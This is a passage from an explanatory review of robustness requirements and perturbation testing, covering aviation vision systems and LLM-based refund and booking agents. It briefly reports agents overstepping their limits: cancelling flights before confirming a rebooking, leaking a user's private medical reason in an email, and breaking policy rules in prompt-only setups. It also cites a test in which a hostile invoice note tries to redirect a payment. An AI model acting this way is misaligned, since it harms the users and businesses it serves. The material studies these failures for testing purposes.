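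That demonstration treated the detector's output on the clear photograph as the correct answer. This saves the work of labelling, but it measures whether the output changes, not whether it is correct. If the detector missed a car in the clear photograph, missing it again in haze does not lower the score. The score for water drops also depended on where the drops landed, so the presenters advise repeating the sweep with different random placements.

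In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested a network that finds drones in video taken from the ground. They added fog to clear frames at ten levels of β. This left the drones' positions unchanged, so the hand-labelled positions could still serve as the answer key. They trained one version of the network on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, repeating the training three times for each. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the drones, raises few false alarms and places its boxes accurately.

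| Fog level (β) | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Testing only in clear air and the thickest fog would have shown that both versions eventually fail. It would have missed the large difference between them in moderate fog, where a developer is most likely to set a limit.

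Levy Birkental and colleagues say the loss is steepest when fog first appears, but this impression comes from the uneven spacing of their fog levels. The step from no fog to β = 0.05 is five times as wide as each later step. Per 0.01 of β, the clear-trained detector lost about 0.04 over that first step and about 0.09 over each of the next two. The sweep has no points between 0 and 0.05, so it can't show where in light fog the loss begins.

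The researchers' values of β also don't correspond to a known visibility. The videos don't include the distance to each object, so they used an artificial depth map that puts the thickest fog in the middle of the frame, where most of the drones are. When they spread the fog evenly instead, the clear-trained detector scored 0.492 at the lightest level, compared with 0.373 with the depth map. Training on fog clearly helped in fog, but it lowered the score in clear air by 0.052. The training fog and the test fog came from the same software, so the improvement is weak evidence about real fog.

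In the study, the clear-trained detector found 92% of the drones in clear air and 38% at a β of 0.07. When it did find one, it placed the box about as accurately as in clear air. For a landing system, failing to detect the runway is usually better than misplacing it, because a misplaced runway gives the pilot wrong guidance rather than none.

Another way to run a sweep is to look for the first failure. Pettersen and Zhu raised the severity of each disturbance in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output on an image changed, then averaged the levels at which this happened over 100 road scenes and everyday photographs. In fog, the Faster R-CNN detector first failed at an average of 70% of the maximum setting, compared with 61% for YOLOv11s and 59% for YOLOv5s. Across seven kinds of weather and lighting, the average was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN and 43.5% for the newer YOLOv11s.

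Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous to rely on above 70% fog. This figure overstates how much fog is safe, because it is an average and many images fail earlier. For another detector, Detectron2, the fog level at which images first failed had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A better requirement would use a fog level at which only a small share of images, such as 5%, have failed.

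### Flight tests in glare and failing light

Engineers can't create fog on demand for a flight test, and some failures are too dangerous to cause in the air. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, built a landing simulator partly for these reasons. Flights are still valuable because they test the whole system at once, including its computer, database and camera.

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its landing system over Florida in a Cessna 182 with FAA staff on board. Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights with eighteen approaches. The first flight was in daylight and clear weather. In two approaches the pilot deliberately made sharp turns, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds before finding it again. The onboard computer could run the runway detector only every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software estimated the runway's place in the image from the camera's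 rotation, which didn't work well in hard turns. Testing the network on the recorded images with no time limit would not have revealed this fault.

The system did well on two of four approaches to a runway that was absent from training. On the other two, it also detected a parallel runway and failed to settle on the right one, and its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance. While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

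The second flight began shortly before sunset, with the sun in view and severe glare on the first few approaches. The system performed well on all the approaches to another runway that was not in its training data, even during sharp turns. On one approach, it slightly underestimated its distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width.

The light then faded over seven approaches to another airport. The system first detected the runway from about 1.4 nautical miles away, and this distance shrank as it got darker but stayed above 1 nautical mile. The system did not engage on the final landing, when the light was far below the stated limit.

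Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system still gave useful guidance that evening when the runway was barely visible on its display, but they also record FAA pilots saying that it failed to detect the runway in evening conditions when the pilots could see it. The two statements may refer to different landing approaches. The camera also explains part of the disagreement, because its fixed aperture and 5-millisecond exposure limit made its images darker than what the pilots saw.

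The distance at which the system finds the runway is a useful measure for a requirement, because it shows performance declining gradually before the system fails completely. But neither flight tested the system in fog, and eighteen approaches are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The developers had also switched off the unfinished component that detects unfamiliar images.

### Proofs that cover a whole range

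Formal verification can cover every level in a range, not just the ones tried in a sweep. The verifier treats the network as a set of equations and either proves that no change within the range alters the answer or finds one that does.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) assesses an Airbus prototype that was not meant for real use. The network takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels from a taxiing aircraft and decides whether it shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. The researchers then checked whether three kinds of change to the image could alter any of those correct answers.

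For brightness, the researchers added an input, b, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount. To prove an image robust, the verifier has to rule out a counterexample at every value of b in the tested range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. For contrast, they multiplied each pixel's difference from a fixed average by a number close to 1. For noise, they let every pixel change independently within a limit. The table shows how many images the verifier proved robust, how many it found a counterexample for, and how many it could not decide in the time allowed. Brightness and noise have a smaller total because the researchers left out 48 images whose analysis took too long.

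| Largest change allowed | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness ±0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast ±10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast ±50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise ±0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise ±0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The network looks far more sensitive to noise than to brightness, as Elboher and colleagues conclude, but the brightness test varies only one number, while the noise test varies 1,024, one for each pixel. The verifier searches for the worst combination of these, which may be a pattern that a camera would almost never produce by chance. The noise results are therefore closer to a test against a deliberate attack than to a test on grainy pictures.

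The brightness result is easier to apply to ordinary conditions, but it doesn't cover glare, which varies across the image and saturates pixels. Each proof applies only to one image and the allowed changes to it, so a new scene needs a new proof.

Larger networks are harder to verify. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues examined a Boeing image classifier with about 100,000 neurons. They ran the verifier on 20 images, for up to two hours each. It proved all 20 robust when each pixel value could change by up to 0.0001, six when the limit was 0.001, and none when it was 0.01. If those values run from 0 to 1, the two smaller limits are below the smallest change an ordinary digital image can record.

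Camera shake is difficult to verify because it moves the contents of the image from pixel to pixel. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) worked out how each pixel's value changes when a camera moves relative to a flat surface, such as a runway. They then put simple upper and lower bounds on those values that a verifier can handle. They applied the method to a network that judges whether a runway is visible. A small shake doesn't change whether the runway is visible, so they could use the same correct answer for every shaken version of an image. They found that the network had weaknesses to camera motion.

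Blur needs another workaround because the exact calculation is hard for verifiers to handle. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, used a second network trained to imitate the manufacturer's model of the blur, placed it in front of the detector, and verified the two together. The proof covers the imitated blur, so it applies to real blur only as far as the imitation is accurate.

### What simulated weather leaves out

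Simulated weather often isn't tied to a measurement that a pilot could use. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that nobody has matched their fog settings to visibility in metres, so a limit of 70% fog can't appear in operating instructions until someone does.

The settings may not even increase difficulty steadily. In Pettersen and Zhu's snow test, every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the first setting, 2.5%, then gradually recovered as the snow got heavier. They attribute this pattern to the software that drew the snow, because all four detectors behaved alike. Without that comparison, the sudden drop could have looked like a weakness in the detectors.

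Simulators also differ from each other in clear weather. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the four other sources. The score of a detector this sensitive to how software draws a runway may depend partly on the drawing style when it is tested in simulated fog. Training on all five sources gave the best average result, but all five were synthetic.

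Real images are scarce because people have to label them by hand. The first version of the *LARD* collection included only 103 frames from real landings, alongside more than 16,000 synthetic images (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025).

Zhu and colleagues warn that even when simulated images look realistic, an error estimate based on them may not apply to real images. They compare simulated airport scenes with real ones using features from a general-purpose vision network, but don't present the result as a safety threshold. Running the same landing system on real and simulated approaches and comparing its errors would give more direct evidence.

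Most sweeps also change one thing at a time. A foggy morning at an airport may also bring dim light, a wet runway and drops on the lens, and a system that copes with each alone may fail when they occur together. For the Airbus classifier, the verifier proved 988 images robust to brightness changes of up to 0.4 and 235 robust to noise of 0.05, but only 69 robust to both at once.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

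Fog, glare and camera shake suit this kind of testing because a tester can usually measure their severity and knows the right answer. Fog doesn't change the runway's position in the image, and when the camera shakes, the tester can calculate the new position using geometry. For many changes to an agent's task, the tester can't measure the severity and doesn't know the right answer.

Varying the inputs in an aviation test can change the right answer. Kouvaros and colleagues also examined a Boeing network that predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle from their positions, headings and speeds. They varied these inputs and required the prediction to stay the same. At the largest variation, the verifier proved that this held for all 50 predictions of a safe landing, but for only 45 of 50 predictions of a collision. The researchers suspect that some of the altered collision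 cases really were safe. A vehicle that slows down may no longer be in the way, and the network would then be right to change its prediction.

Changes to an agent's instructions often have this effect. Suppose a customer of the online shop writes, "My kettle arrived broken, please refund order 4417." If a tester rewrites the message in slang, the agent should still pay the refund. If the tester deletes the order number, the agent may have to ask for it or look it up. If the tester deletes "arrived broken", the shop's policy may no longer allow a refund. An agent that pays in all three cases would look robust to a tester who still counted a refund as the correct answer each time, though it may have broken the policy in the third.

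Instructions also lack a natural scale of severity. Doubling β in the fog formula has a definite meaning, but there is no agreed way to make a message twice as vague. Counting the changed words doesn't help much, since the slang version may change every word without changing the task, while removing two words can change what the customer is owed.

Faults in an agent's tools are more like fog. A tester can set the payment tool's response time or error rate and raise either in steps. If the tool recovers within the episode, the correct result is usually still one refund of the right amount. If it stays down, the agent can't issue the refund and should tell the customer or pass the case to staff. Similarly, in very thick fog the runway is still in the same place, but the landing system's correct output is a warning that it can't find the runway.

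A detector's answers have no effect on recorded frames, but an agent's actions change what it sees next, which makes these tests harder to compare. If the payment tool times out, one agent may try again, another may check whether the first payment went through, and a third may apologise to the customer. Each agent then has different information, so the tester can't compare their next steps one by one. The tester can still compare how the episodes end, for example whether the customer received exactly one refund.

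## Writing a robustness requirement

A requirement that "the agent shall be robust to tool errors" has the same fault as one that a landing camera "works in bad weather", because nobody can test it. A testable version for the online shop's refund agent might read:

> When the payment tool times out on one to three calls in a row and then recovers, the agent shall leave the customer with exactly one refund of the correct amount, whether or not the timed-out calls went through. It shall do so for at least 95% of the requests that it handles correctly when the tool works, and the test must show this with 95% confidence. If a fourth call in a row times out, the agent shall make no more payment calls, tell the customer that the refund is unconfirmed, and pass the case to staff.

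### The fields of a requirement

This requirement has seven fields, and leaving out any of them would let a bad agent pass or make the result meaningless.

| Field | In this requirement | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The payment tool times out | An agent may handle timeouts but not wrong data |
| Range of severity | One to three calls in a row | Every agent fails if the tool never recovers |
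| Required behaviour | Exactly one refund of the correct amount | An agent that apologises and pays nothing might otherwise pass |
| Measure | Share of correct endings, among requests it normally gets right | Ordinary mistakes would otherwise count as timeout failures |
| Threshold | At least 95% | "Usually" could mean 51% or 99% |
| Confidence | 95% | 19 successes in 20 attempts could be luck |
| Response beyond the range | Stop paying, inform the customer, pass to staff | The agent might otherwise retry all day |

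The clause about earlier payments is needed because a timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. The shop may already have sent the money. If testers simulated only failed payments, an agent that always retries would pass the test and then refund some real customers twice.

The first three fields follow a form that Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed for vision systems in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*: a precisely defined change to the image, a range for that change, and a rule for whether each output should stay the same. In one example, they added noise to a street photograph, too faint for people to see. The detector YOLO v4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car it had missed before. Under a rule that the output must not change, both changes count as failures, even though the second was an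 improvement.

Aviation has a counterpart to the last field. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe guidance that the European regulator, EASA, is developing. Under this guidance, developers would state the range and distribution of each operating parameter. They would also describe scenarios outside the design conditions, so that users know the system's limits and what it falls back on.

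### Four kinds of required behaviour

The simplest behaviour to require is the same result, such as the same $40 refund when the customer writes in slang.

Other changes should alter the result in a known way. If the tester raises the price on the order from $40 to $60, the refund should rise to $60. Testers call both kinds of rule metamorphic relations, and use them to check many altered cases without working out each answer separately.

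A requirement can also allow a limited loss of performance. Suppose the agent normally succeeds on 92% of requests, and the shop accepts 89% when the conversation contains a long history about other orders. The relative degradation, the share of the normal score lost, is 3.3%. The requirement also needs a minimum score, because a limit on the loss alone would favour weak agents. An agent that falls from 40% to 39% has lost only 2.5% of its score.

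Finally, the right behaviour may be to stop or ask. For example, if a customer who has bought two kettles writes "refund my kettle", the agent can't know which one they mean. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) matches the response to what the agent lacks. If a required detail is missing, the agent should ask for that detail by name. If it can't tell whether an earlier action worked, it should check again without trying anything new. If the next step would commit the user to something they haven't approved, it should explain the consequences and request approval.

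A requirement to ask questions needs a matching requirement to act when no question is needed, or an agent that questioned every customer would pass. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in *AgentAbstain* to test both. The two tasks in a pair differ in one respect, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always holds back therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

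Some failures occurred because agents asked too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported the problem. A tester who read only the final message would mistake this for a sensible refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore also check the tool-call record for the action the agent should have withheld. The shop's requirement should likewise state that the agent asks before it pays.

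### Where conditions and thresholds come from

One source of conditions is hazard analysis, which works backwards from harm. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation. They list the people a system affects, what each of them values, and how the system could cause them to lose it. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Every tool worked properly, so a list of technical faults would not have included this case. The analysis produces a requirement that emails leave out private reasons unless the user has authorised sharing them.

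For the shop, the same steps start with the owner, who values paying each claim once. The loss is paying a claim twice, which a retry after a timeout could cause. But hazard analysis can produce far more requirements than anyone could test. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran an automated hazard analysis for an assistant that handles medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They sampled 205 and had a language model merge these into 77.

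Incident records show which hazards have already happened, provided the logs identify the cause. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's research agent. Users complained that it missed easy-to-find information, but the team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, bad choices of source or tool failures until it began recording each step in production. Without such a record, a developer who receives a complaint doesn't know which condition to test.

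How often a condition occurs helps to set the threshold. Suppose the shop can accept failures on 10% of all requests. If 80% of requests arrive under ordinary conditions and the agent fails on 8% of those, these failures make up 6.4% of all requests. That leaves 3.6% for failures under other conditions, so the agent may fail on 18% of the remaining requests. The timeout requirement fits within this limit, because an agent that normally gets 92% right and keeps 95% of those successes still succeeds on at least 87% of requests during timeouts, and so fails on at most 13%.

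This calculation is less useful for rare conditions. If one request in a thousand triggers a fault, the agent could fail all of those requests and lower its overall success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The threshold for a rare fault should depend mainly on how much harm a failure would do.

### Limits set by human performance

For a vision system, engineers can also set the range of severity by what people can still recognise. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's.

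They needed one scale for very different changes. A setting in the image software wouldn't do, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark photograph and ruin a bright one. They used an existing measure of image quality called visual information fidelity, or VIF, which is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. Their measure of visual change is

Δv = 1 − VIF

so it runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, when no visual information remains. They count changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, as 0.

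About 2,000 people then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 altered images of each kind and five people judging every image. They sorted the images by Δv and looked for the Δv at which people did significantly worse. For frost, accuracy stayed steady up to a Δv of 0.84, and people kept giving the same answers as for the original images up to 0.91.

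Each limit sets the range over which one requirement applies. Up to 0.84, a system must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. Up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers as consistently as it does when the image has barely changed. Testers can check the second requirement without knowing the correct answers.

None of the 13 image classifiers they tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but this sounds worse than it is. Under noise, ResNet-50 was 0.45 percentage points less accurate than on the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points in that estimate. The upper limit on its loss was therefore

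0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 points

The requirement allowed no loss, so ResNet-50 failed. A network with no true loss would also fail about 19 times in 20, because it would have to do measurably better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. If the requirement had allowed a loss of up to 2 points, ResNet-50 would have passed.

The human limits apply only to the task and the type of image that people saw. On CIFAR-10, a different collection of small, blurry images, the frost limit for accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.61. For the runway camera, engineers would need to test pilots looking at runways, probably for longer than a fifth of a second.

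In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 14 kinds of change and 7,718 people. No network matched human accuracy over the whole scale, although three did better than people in very heavy noise. They found that the five fixed levels of motion blur in ImageNet-C covered only a third of the scale. Their score weights every level of change equally, but they suggest adjusting the weights to suit the place of use, such as giving heavy snow more weight in the Arctic.

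Human performance is a reasonable minimum for a system that takes over a person's task, but matching it doesn't make the system safe. For example, pilots can't see the runway in thick fog either, so the requirement still has to state what the system does in those conditions.

The shop could apply the same idea to its staff by showing several clerks the same vague messages and asking which order each would refund. If they all choose the same order, the agent should choose it too, and if they disagree, it should ask. Ge and colleagues describe a benchmark for form-filling assistants that works similarly. People judge whether each piece of personal information is necessary and relevant, and when the resulting label is "unsure", the assistant is right to ask the user. The labels depend on whom the researchers ask and how they settle disagreements.

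### Combinations of conditions

Separate requirements for scratched lenses and poor light don't cover both conditions at once, as with a scratched lens at dusk. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for listing such combinations for car cameras.

They start from an existing list of 30 noise factors that can degrade a camera's output, and drop those that only affect the frame rate or cause lost frames. The rest fall into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three states; a lens scratch, for example, can be absent, low or high. Engineers then list the combinations of states within each group and remove those that can't occur together. Each row of the resulting table, called a situation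 coverage grid, supplies the conditions for one requirement. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in a given row.

The usage group has six factors and 144 possible combinations, of which 108 remain. The five grids have 252 rows in total. But scratches are in the usage grid and low light is in the environment grid, so no single row describes a scratched lens at dusk. Combining one row from each grid in every possible way would give about 80.6 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

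Some of the states also need better definitions. The researchers suggest calling a scratch "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. The AI would then meet a requirement to work with "low" scratches by definition. Engineers could avoid this by basing the definitions on the scratch's width or the share of the lens it covers. The paper is a proposal, and its expert judgements are illustrative.

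### Requirements for the refund agent

The table below lists requirements for five conditions the shop might expect. The numbers are hypothetical, and every threshold must hold with 95% confidence. As in the timeout example, the 95% and 98% thresholds apply to requests the agent handles correctly in the matching normal case.

| Condition and range | Required behaviour | Threshold | Beyond the range |
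|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request: the message fits two or three orders | Ask which order before paying | 95%, with needless questions on at most 5% of clear requests | Pass to staff |
| Outdated policy document: the prompt contains the old 30-day policy, but the policy tool returns the current 14-day one | Refuse refunds on days 15 to 30 and leave other decisions unchanged | 98% | If the tool returns no current policy, make no decision and pass to staff |
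| Irrelevant history: up to 50 earlier messages about other orders | Make the same decision as without the history | At most 3 points below the normal score, and at least 85% | Start a new session with only the request and the order record |
| Tool timeout: one to three payment calls in a row | Leave exactly one refund of the correct amount | 95% | Stop paying, tell the customer and pass to staff |
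| Renamed tool field: one field in the order record has a new name but the same meaning | Refund the same amount | 95% | If the meaning is unclear, pay nothing and alert the developers |

The policy row has the highest threshold because one outdated document could affect every customer until someone replaces it. The last row discourages guessing because a field called "amount" could hold the price before or after a discount.

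Each condition is either present or absent, so there are 32 combinations, few enough to test them all. If the shop can't run that many tests, it could start with combinations of conditions that share a cause. For instance, a software update to the payment service might rename a field and cause timeouts on the same day.

### Success rates and absolute prohibitions

A 95% threshold allows one failure in twenty, which is too many for some kinds of failure. "No refund without a verified order" should therefore be a separate rule that allows no failures.

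No number of successful tests can prove that an agent will never break a rule, so the shop should enforce the rule in the payment tool where it can. Before paying a refund, the tool can use ordinary code to check that the order exists, belongs to this customer and has no earlier refund, and that the amount doesn't exceed the price. The check for earlier refunds also prevents double payment after a timeout, if the shop's records are up to date.

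Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules for three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and the medical records assistant, whose rules a language model had written. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the rules, and that 88 of those needed only simple checks. They compared agents that had the rules only in their prompts with agents whose tools also enforced them. On airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of runs when it had only the prompt. With the checks, it could not break those rules, and its success rate was 70% instead of 68%, a difference that could easily be chance. On in-car tasks, the success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The researchers suggest that the error message from a blocked tool call helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

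Code can confirm that an order exists, but not that a customer's kettle is broken or that the agent's explanation to the customer is true. Developers sometimes replace a vague rule with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues describe a rule that blocks compensation until the customer writes the exact word "compensation". This would stop the agent from volunteering money, but it would also turn away a customer who asked to be "paid back for the trouble".

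Prohibitions also don't ensure that the customer gets the refund. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely. An agent that never pays anyone satisfies the shop's rule, so the shop also has to test the success rate.

### Operating conditions for language-model agents

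The table for the refund agent is a small part of an operational design domain. Several researchers have proposed something similar for language-model agents in general. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the same term, and its domain covers what an agent is allowed to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but not be allowed in it during certain hours. When the agent leaves its domain, either a person takes over or the agent moves to a "minimal risk condition", a safe state its designers planned in advance.

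*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes a specification that sets an agent's background knowledge, the tools it may use, and the checks and approvals its actions need. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) proposes that developers specify how an agent handles ambiguity, retries, errors and partial results from tools.

These are formats and proposals, and it is hard to find a published domain for a deployed language-model agent with limits as exact as those on visibility and sun angle for Daedalean's landing system. There is also little research on the subject. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering such agents, and requirements made up the smallest share of the contributions they counted.

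### When nobody can list the conditions

The shortage may have a deeper cause, which is that nobody can list every website, file and request an open-ended agent will encounter. A landing camera has a fixed job, and engineers can describe most of what affects it with a few dozen quantities. An open-ended agent may browse the web, edit files and send email for anyone who asks. Any set of requirements for it will omit conditions that matter, so passing every requirement could create false confidence.

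Hong and colleagues' review of 80 security and safety benchmarks supports the objection. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, while five of the 25 for agents with a specific job did. Benchmarks reflect what interests researchers, so companies may do better in private, but the difference fits the view that rules are easier to write for a narrow job.

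The most direct reply is to restrict the task. Doshi and colleagues argue for narrow agents on these grounds. A refund agent has only a few tools, so developers can list what it can do even though customers can write anything to it. But the restriction also removes much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. A customer who wants a refund and advice on a replacement may need a second agent or a member of staff.

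Developers can also restrict permissions, which limits harm even from conditions that nobody foresaw. Capping refunds at the order price works whether a strange message, a corrupted record or a model error led to the request. Doshi and colleagues propose sorting sequences of actions into those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it permits freely, and those a user must confirm. They accept less autonomy and usefulness in return for stronger guarantees. Blocking all email after the agent reads the calendar would protect private appointments but also stop it from telling people that their meeting had moved. Asking for confirmation avoids this, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. The researchers checked their approach in a formal model and had not yet built it into a working agent.

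The third reply is to require the agent to stop safely whenever it meets something outside its list. This covers unforeseen conditions in principle, but only if the agent recognises them. The *AgentAbstain* results suggest that recognising a reason to stop is difficult even when it is one of eight known types. Stopping also takes up staff time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, treats frequent stopping as a possible sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits.

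Developers can choose how cautious an agent should be, at least for familiar cases. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores several possible next actions. Its developers use example instructions with known answers to set a cut-off score, so that the actions above it include the correct one with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. If only one action scores above the cut-off, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks for help. Choosing a higher probability generally makes the robot ask for help more often. The guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the examples, so it is weakest for the unforeseen conditions that safe stopping is supposed to cover.

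The objection therefore rules out a complete list of conditions for an open-ended agent, but a partial list is still useful. The shop can still learn whether its agent handles timeouts, and fix it if it doesn't. For conditions missing from the list, the shop has to rely mainly on limits to what the agent can do, because those are the only protection here that doesn't depend on a person or the agent recognising the problem first.

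## How perturbation tests for agents are built

A perturbation test gives an agent two versions of the same task, one normal and one with a controlled change, and compares the results. The online shop could use one to check whether its refund agent meets the requirement on payment timeouts.

### The procedure

The tester starts with tasks the agent can already do, so a failure on an altered version can't be explained by an inability to do the original task. *CPU-ARC* (2026), a study of a system that stores and reuses a model's reasoning, describes tests that alter only problems the system already answers correctly.

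The tester then changes only one thing. If the customer's message and the payment tool both change and the agent fails, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure.

The changed version must still be a fair test of the original task. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) check before the agent runs that the altered task is well formed, that the tester permits the edit, that the task is still the same, and that it can still be completed. A task counts as the same if the edit doesn't change its defining facts, such as the amount and payee of a payment, or the conditions for finishing it. The table applies these four checks to a task in which an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A.

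| Change | Check it fails | Fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| A note in the invoice asks for payment to B | None | Yes |
| The main payment route is down, but an approved backup works | None | Yes |
| New text in a field that testers may not edit | Permitted edit | No |
| The invoice's payee changes from A to B | Same task | No |
| A required field is missing | Well formed | No |
| Every approved payment route is down | Possible to complete | No |

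Shahriyar and colleagues wrote the checks for tests of deliberate attacks, such as the note in the first row, but the checks apply equally to tests of accidents.

Two quicker ways to check whether an edited task is still a fair test are unreliable. One is to replay a saved solution and see whether it still works. Among 96 versions of 16 tasks, the saved solution failed on 32 that were still fair because another approved route remained, and worked on 16 that were no longer fair because the definition of success had changed. The other is to accept any edit that a language model measures as leaving the text similar to the original. Depending on the model, this accepted 75% to 100% of edits that changed the task and rejected 24% to 45% of the fair tests with a hostile note like the one in the table. Adding a note changes the text more than swapping one payee for another does.

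Both versions of a task must run from the same starting state, with the same model, scaffold, tools and time limit. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes abandoning a planned comparison because one group of agents would have received a modified copy of the code and the other the original, so tasks with the same name would have differed between the groups.

Finally, the tester grades the state the agent leaves behind, such as whether the customer received exactly one refund of the right amount. Grading the exact sequence of steps would fail an agent for taking different steps, which perturbations often require.

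### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic relations, the rules that let a tester check altered cases without working out each answer, date from 1998, when computer scientists introduced them for ordinary software. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1 and for π − 1. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as

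Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test. If the inputs x₁ to xₙ satisfy the relation Rᵢ, their outputs should satisfy the relation Rₒ. For paraphrases, Rᵢ is "x₂ means the same as x₁" and Rₒ is "the two outputs are equal".

Perturbation tests for agents need to compare something other than output text, because two successful episodes rarely produce the same text. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares what the agent achieved. If two differently worded requests ask for the same meeting, the calendar should contain that meeting in both cases, whatever steps the agent took.

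Suppose the original message to the shop is "My kettle arrived broken, please refund order 4417."

- **Valid:** "The kettle in order 4417 was smashed when I opened the box. Please refund me." The agent should pay the same refund.
- **Invalid:** "My kettle broke, please refund order 4417." This looks like a paraphrase, but the kettle may now have broken in use, which the shop's policy may not cover. An agent that pays the first claim and questions this one is right, and the test would mark it as wrong.
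- **Borderline:** "My kettle arrived damaged, please refund order 4417." A dented kettle may still boil water, and two clerks could reasonably disagree about the refund. The shop should settle its policy on dents before using this version, or leave it out.

False alarms are common in perturbation tests. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations (rules for how changing an input should affect the output) from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. When they checked 937 reported violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. The tests covered text tasks such as judging sentiment, and the rate of false alarms may be different for agents. Still, a tester should read a sample of the failures before reporting a failure rate.

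A relation can also miss faults. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses both versions of a refund request still satisfies the relation. Testers can prevent this by starting with tasks that the agent normally gets right.

### A full example: ReliabilityBench

Gupta built 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. Ordinary code then checks that the cheaper of two flights has a confirmed booking in Bob's name. The check accepts any sequence of steps that produces this booking, but it would also pass an agent that booked both flights. A check on the final state therefore also has to confirm that the agent didn't change anything it shouldn't have.

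The benchmark varies the wording of the request and the behaviour of the tools. The level of rewording, ε, takes three values:

- At 0, the request is unchanged.
- At 0.1, it has synonyms, different date formats or a different order of conditions.
- At 0.2, it can also have irrelevant details, corrections partway through or a full paraphrase.

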